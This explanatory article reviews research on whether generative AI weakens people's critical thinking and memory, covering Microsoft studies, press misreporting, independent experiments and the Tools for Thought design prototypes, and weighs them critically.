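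Trust in AI may make people careless, but Lee and colleagues state that their analysis "does not establish causation". Workers may be confident in the AI because the task is easy, and easy tasks, such as correcting grammar, need less thought. It could also be that people who check the AI's work carefully find mistakes and lose confidence in it.

The survey is even less able to show that anyone's ability declined. Researchers would need to measure ability at least twice, and preferably compare people who used AI with people who didn't. The colonoscopy researchers at least had detection rates from before the AI arrived. Lee and colleagues surveyed each worker only once, and asked about effort and behaviour, not ability. Making less effort might weaken workers' abilities over time, but their answers would not reveal it.

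Self-reports are also an unreliable measure of effort. The researchers noticed that some workers confused less effort overall with less effort on critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. A worwho accepts a good draft after a quick but sensible check might report no critical thinking. The sample was also young (72% were under 35) and included no one who avoided AI.

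### How the press reported the survey

Several news outlets reported a decline anyway. 404 Media ran the headline *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”*, presenting a phrase from the paper's introduction as its finding. Lee and colleagues had used the phrase when summarising Bainbridge's 1983 argument about operators who lose practice, and their study did not measure atrophy.

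404 Media also said that the more people use AI at work, the less critical thinking they do. The survey linked less critical thinking to confidence in AI, which is different from the amount of use, since someone could use AI all day and distrust it. Live Science's *Using AI reduces your critical thinking skills, Microsoft study warns* made a claim about skills, which the survey did not test.

Berger (2025) was more careful in the body of the *Fortune* article *AI might already be warping our brains* than its headline suggests. Berger described the results as associations and attributed the "atrophied" phrase to earlier work. The article also quoted Lev Tankelevitch, who worked on both the survey and the school experiment. Tankelevitch gave a much milder summary, saying that people who see a task as low-stakes may review the output less critically.

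The researchers are partly to blame for the confusion, because they wrote in their list of contributions that AI tools reduce the effort of critical thinking "while also encouraging over-reliance on AI". Their survey can't support that causal claim. They may well be right to worry that people who never think critically about small tasks will be out of practice for large ones, but that worry comes from older research on automation and skill.

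### Independent research from 2026

Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, tested memory in an experiment closer to office work. They asked 60 adults in Quebec to write short answers to 12 questions, such as what threatens sea turtles. Half used a chatbot and could check its answers on the web, and half used an ordinary web search engine. About 30 minutes after the last answer, everyone took a surprise memory test.

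The chatbot users reported less effort and remembered slightly less, with 43.3% correct against 50.6% for web search. The difference in scores was not statistically significant, which looks more favorable to chatbots than the school experiment, but the analysis included only 56 people. A true gap of 15 points would fit the result about as well as no gap. Marois and colleagues warn against treating it as strong evidence that the two methods are equal.

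How people used the tools may have mattered more. The 17 chatbot users who checked at least one answer on the web scored 51.2% on the memory test, while the 10 who never checked scored 29.8%. In both groups, people who pasted in more of their answers remembered less. Neither pattern proves much, since these results were exploratory and keener people probably check more and copy less. Still, the link with copying is consistent with the pupils learning little from the chatbot's words when they pasted them into their notes.

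The two experiments are consistent, because one compared the chatbot with web search and the other with note-taking. Note-taking is harder for a chatbot to beat. People who search the web can copy as easily as people who use a chatbot, and the web searchers pasted in about half of their answers word for word.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a review from Stanford University, covers far more research. The AI Hub for Education published it in November, and Schwartz (2026) reported on it for *Education Week* in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* Of the 1,686 papers in the AI Hub's collection, only 52 met the reviewers' standard for showing cause and effect, and 42 of those dealt with students' use of AI. But the field is growing quickly. An earlier edition from March (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found just 20 such papers, none of them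 on students in American schools.

Walker and colleagues distinguish between using AI to produce work and using it to learn. The evidence on producing work is close to what Sellen would predict. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas. In another, beginners in Canada who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but showed limited understanding of the solution.

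A third study used a mathematics platform where some problems were plain text, which students could paste into a chatbot, and others relied on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and did worse on them in supervised tests, relative to the graph problems. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not see who used a chatbot. But it comes from students' ordinary work, where nobody had told them to use AI or how to use it.

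Studies of students who use AI to explain material or guide their practice have had mixed results. Some found that students learned more, including two in which American college students used general-purpose chatbots to learn something unfamiliar and then did better on tests they took without AI. Others found no benefit over ordinary materials. The English pupils used a chatbot in this way, so their result alone does not show how chatbots affect learning in general. Their preference for the chatbot is more typical. The reviewers found that students often report a better experience with AI without learning more.

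The review has its own weaknesses, since most of the papers it collected are preprints, an AI did the first round of screening, and many of the studies took place in universities. But its strict selection is an advantage in this field. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reported on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which had favoured AI. Pooled results can mislead if the original studies let students keep the AI during the test, because the test then partly measures the AI. Kreijkes and colleagues say several studies did this.

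Walker and colleagues found some gains that lasted from three days to a week, but no evidence on whether AI improves learning over longer periods. The harms they describe also come mostly from short studies. Sellen is concerned about what happens to people's judgement after years of using AI, and no experiment in the review ran long enough to measure that.

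## Tools designed to make people think

Sellen's optimism depends on designers building AI that helps people think. Microsoft researchers are trying to do this in a project called Tools for Thought. They have built a series of prototypes and tested most of them on fewer than thirty people. They have also run one larger experiment, on writing, and Sellen co-wrote the paper about it.

### The project and Sellen's part in it

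The project began in June 2024. According to Microsoft Research's *Tools for Thought* (2024), it aims to create AI that helps people understand a job as well as finish it. One strand, "Working With Purpose", deals with work over time, such as a project with months of meetings. Researchers look for ways to get people to state their goals so that the AI can use them. The other, "Thinking By Doing", deals with work in the moment, when someone is reading or writing.

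Richard Banks and Sean Rintel lead the *Tools for Thought* team at Microsoft Research, which now lists Sellen as a collaborator. She had a larger part in 2025, when a version of the project page named her and Leon Reicherts as owners of a workstream on learning and understanding, which covered how generative AI affects people's understanding and memory of what they are doing, and how to design tools that "provably augment human cognition". The other workstreams were critical thinking (owned by Advait Sarkar), meetings (Rintel), metacognition (Lev Tankelevitch) and diversity of thought (Pratik Ghosh). The 2025 prototypes test an idea Sellen shares, but she did not co-write the papers on them.

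The team has also helped run workshops at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, in Yokohama in 2025 and Barcelona in 2026. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, by the organisers of the first workshop, describes a common approach in the designs people brought, called process-oriented support. The AI helps with difficulties that come up during a task, and users solve the task themselves. They reason forward to an answer instead of working backward from the AI's answer to check it. Such an AI might ask the hospital manager when the queue began to grow, whereas an ordinary chatbot would draft the report.

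Users' reports that such a tool helps them think are weak evidence that it does. The English pupils rated the chatbot more helpful than notes but learned less from it. Better work is stronger evidence, although the AI may be the cause of the improvement. To address Sellen's worry about deskilling, researchers would need to show that people are more capable after the tool is switched off.

### Feedback on the user's own reasoning

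Microsoft Research's *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* (2025) describes three prototypes from that year's CHI conference. In a study of one of them, 21 people used two AI tools on a simulated investment task. RecommendAI suggested what to do, and users decided whether to accept its suggestions. With ExtendAI, users wrote down their reasoning, and the AI then commented on it. Someone who wanted to put most of the money into technology shares would have to say why, and the AI might point out that those shares tend to fall together.

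People built more diversified portfolios when they used ExtendAI. They also felt it supported their reasoning better, though it took more mental effort. Some found its feedback too general to act on. It also often echoed their first thoughts, which risked reinforcing their biases. RecommendAI gave people ideas they might not have considered, but some couldn't see the reasons behind them.

This test measured users' opinions and how diversified their portfolios were. Diversification usually reduces risk, so the ExtendAI portfolios were probably better for a cautious investor. The researchers did not report whether anyone invested more wisely afterwards without help.

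Another prototype, YES AND, simulates a group of experts from different fields who take turns in a conversation with the user. At the end, an AI called Sage sums up the discussion and leaves the user to work out a conclusion. Microsoft Research explains the design but gives no test results.

### A writing tool, step by step

Sarkar demonstrated a more ambitious prototype in a talk at TEDAI Vienna, a TED conference on AI, in September 2025. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (Sarkar, 2025), an annotated transcript of the talk, describes a fictional employee called Clara, whose company sells bottled drinks. She has to write a proposal on how the company should respond to an industry report about sustainable packaging.

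Clara loads the industry report, an internal report and the transcript of a meeting. The tool shows a summary of each section. She chooses a "consumers" lens, which makes the summaries emphasise what matters about customers. She picks out sections to read in full, highlighting passages and making notes as she reads. Short AI-written comments and critiques, which Sarkar calls provocations, appear alongside the text.

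In another pane, Clara builds an outline of her argument by hand, with links to the source documents. The interface has no chat box. The AI turns her outline into a draft, writes a paragraph when she adds a heading, and changes a paragraph's length when she resizes it. She can also preview a more practical or more inspirational tone. As Clara writes some passages herself, the tool shows provocations, which are counterarguments or notes about fallacies.

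The AI writes most of the sentences, while Clara decides what to read closely and what to argue. Suppose her outline includes the claim that customers will pay more for recycled bottles, based on a survey in the industry report. A provocation might be, "Do people who say this in a survey also do it in a shop?" Clara could look for sales figures in the internal report, weaken the claim, or reject the objection because her plan wouldn't raise the price.

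Sarkar says that rejecting a provocation is fine if the user understands the work well enough to do so confidently. But Clara could also dismiss it without thinking, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log, and the software would record the same click either way.

The tool is a compromise on Sellen's point about making things, because Clara still makes the outline but the tool writes the paragraphs. She keeps most of the benefit if people learn mainly by choosing and arranging their points, but less of it if they learn by finding the words. With Sarkar's tool, the hospital manager might type "referrals rose" as a heading and get a fluent paragraph wrongly saying that referrals caused the delays, unless a provocation happened to raise doubts about the dates.

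Sarkar told the audience that studies of such tools were promising, and that the tools could restore critical thinking, reverse the loss of creativity and help people remember what they read and wrote. He is more cautious in his footnotes. For creativity, he cites a study by Ian Drosos and colleagues in which 24 people drew up shortlists with AI. The shortlists were more varied when provocations accompanied the AI's suggestions, but he notes that the difference was not statistically significant. Microsoft Research reports the more varied shortlists without this caveat. Sarkar's evidence on memory is a study by Reicherts and colleagues that was still unpublished when he annotated the talk.

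### How much friction

In "AI should challenge, not obey", published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024, Sarkar argues that AI should expose flawed reasoning, ask probing questions and offer other points of view. All of this adds friction, meaning anything that makes the user stop and think. The right amount is hard to find, because users get frustrated when there is too much friction and ignore it when there is too little.

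In *Are We On Track?*, Chen, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2025) had 15 professionals compare two ways for an AI to keep a meeting to its goals. One was a live chart of how the conversation related to the goals, and the other was a question that popped up when the discussion drifted or nobody had set a goal. People welcomed the chart because it didn't interrupt, but it had no direct influence on what the team did. The question made teams pause and reflect, since someone had to respond even to dismiss it, but people found it socially disruptive.

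Some participants wanted to see the question privately. One said they could then agree with the AI without anyone knowing. But a private question wouldn't make the whole team stop. Microsoft Research suggests the AI start with a quiet cue and become more insistent if the team stays off track.

The Meeting Purpose Assistant prompts people to think before a meeting, so it doesn't interrupt the meeting itself. It asks organisers and attendees what the meeting is for, what might get in the way and what success would look like. They have to work out the answers themselves and give them in their own words, and the assistant then returns a short summary they can share.

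In a study with 18 participants, some noticed concerns they had overlooked, and some restructured or cancelled their meetings. Cancelling a pointless meeting is a benefit, but the study mainly collected people's reactions and couldn't show that the meetings they kept went any better.

Researchers have since tested the underlying idea on 361 employees of a global technology company, over two weeks and 7,196 meetings. One group answered brief questions about their goals before meetings, and both groups rated their meetings afterwards. The questions had no statistically significant effect on how effective people thought their meetings were. Both groups reported thinking more about goals, and the researchers believe the rating forms prompted this, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The trial used a simple survey and no AI assistant, so it doesn't prove that the assistant fails,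 but it is much stronger evidence than the reactions of 18 people and should lower expectations for the assistant.

### The *New Future of Work Report 2025*

In the report that Sellen co-edited, Butler and colleagues describe this trial more favourably. They say it found that reflecting on goals "can drive effective meeting behaviors", but do not mention in that passage that it found no effect on meeting effectiveness.

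The report's chapter on teamwork applies the idea of an AI that challenges people to groups. In one experiment it cites, a language model played devil's advocate while a group made decisions with help from another AI. The group became better at judging when to rely on that AI's advice. In a second experiment, groups with an AI facilitator scored 22% higher on a measure of information sharing than groups with no facilitator, but neither AI nor human facilitators changed the groups' decisions.

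### Goals and steps before the draft

The best evidence so far comes from *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), which Sellen co-wrote. In the experiment, 297 American workers wrote two short briefs with an AI: a proposal on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week, and advice to a client on hybrid working.

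All the workers had a chatbot next to an editable document. For the first brief only, 153 of them also had what the researchers call a scaffold. After typing a request, the worker saw a panel with questions about what message the brief should convey, who would read it and what the reader should do as a result. A second panel offered ways to analyse the problem, structures for the brief and issues to consider. The AI then wrote a draft based on the worker's choices. The panels were based on an earlier prototype by Drosos and colleagues. Microsoft has released the prototype's code under the name Promptions.

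Another AI model scored the briefs from 1 to 4. Workers with the scaffold scored 0.09 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.16). If the scores follow a bell curve, a brief written with the scaffold would score higher than one written without it about 58 times in 100. Human raters, who read a fifth of the briefs, saw a much larger gap of 0.44 points. But they read the briefs with formatting, and the scaffolded ones had more headings, whereas the AI model scored plain text.

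The scaffold also gave the AI better instructions, which could explain the better first briefs even if people didn't think harder. The second brief is better evidence because nobody had the scaffold. Workers who had used it earlier still scored 0.07 points higher (0.004 to 0.136), and their prompts stated goals more clearly and divided up the task better. They seem to have learned something about directing an AI, which matters because Sellen says specifying is one of the two jobs left to people. But they wrote the second brief in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the skill lasts. It also didn't test how well they wrote without AI.

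Three days later, the researchers asked the workers what they had written about. Only 159 replied. Among them, 65% of the scaffold group could name the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of the others, and 54% could name the second, compared with 38%. These estimates are very imprecise. After adjustment, the scaffold multiplied the odds of remembering the first topic by about five, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 21. Naming a topic is also a weak test of memory, since someone could remember writing about a four-day week but not what they recommended.

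The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, which makes results this close to the significance threshold less convincing. Even so, this is the only test described here that found better work after the researchers took the tool away.

### A company studying its own products

Microsoft sells AI assistants and employs the people who study their harms. In September 2025, Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* raised this conflict of interest, noting that technology companies' research on their own products often promotes them. The article found a "particular spin" in the survey of 319 workers, which suggested that automating many tasks could usefully free people for other work. Microsoft declined the magazine's interview requests, though Tankelevitch sent a statement. The article does not name Sellen or discuss her papers, but the objection applies to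 them too.

Microsoft's researchers can reply that they publish results that don't help the company, such as those from the school experiment and the meeting trial. Undark also reported that some experts think such findings may show companies are taking the risks seriously.

The summaries are more concerning than the data. According to a heading on the Tools for Thought page, AI reflection on meeting goals "improves effectiveness", but the same page reports the trial that did not show this. University researchers oversell their results too, so this may have little to do with Microsoft's commercial interests. Readers should still trust the studies over the summaries, and independent researchers should repeat the important studies.

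### Whether people want to think

Users and employers may prefer speed. Briana Vecchione, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Undark that workers might skip critical thinking because they have a deadline. She was discussing the survey of workers, not Sellen's proposals.

The scaffold experiment supports this objection. Workers spent about 28 minutes on the first brief with the scaffold and 16 without it. Those who had the scaffold rated the AI as less helpful, felt less in control and reported a heavier mental load. A company that relied on user ratings would drop the scaffold, even though it produced better briefs. On the second brief, about 40% of all the workers pasted the task's wording into the chatbot, even though the best briefs would earn a £20 bonus.

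Butler and colleagues offer a partial reply by citing research in which workers were reluctant to adopt AI that their employers imposed and that put efficiency ahead of quality and creativity. But workers who dislike an imposed tool may still not choose a slower one.

A better reply is that on the second brief, workers who had used the scaffold did better than the others in almost the same time, just under 11 minutes. If that effect lasted, employers could use the scaffold for occasional training, like the coach Sellen and Horvitz proposed, and let people work quickly the rest of the time. Someone would first have to test whether the effect lasts for weeks.

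### What "human-centred" can hide

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest objects to the term "human-centred AI". *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (Guest, 2026) defines AI as a relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to do some of people's cognitive work. On this definition, even an abacus can count as AI, because it takes over some mental arithmetic. All AI then involves human thinking, so calling some of it "human-centred" doesn't distinguish it from the rest. Guest thinks that we should ask whether a technology enhances people's thinking, harmfully displaces it or neutrally replaces it, and that hiding the human part makes this harder to see.

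Guest criticizes the label in general, not Sellen's work in particular. But the criticism is relevant because Microsoft Research calls Tools for Thought "A People-Centric AI Project". Sarkar's writing tool takes over most of Clara's drafting and may also improve her argument, and a buyer can't tell from either "people-centric" or "tool for thought" which effect is larger.

The team's best reply is that it runs experiments to find out. But so far its writing experiment has only compared two ways of using AI. Kewenig and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't contradict evidence that people remember less when they work with AI than without it. To answer Guest, they would need a third group that writes the briefs without AI.
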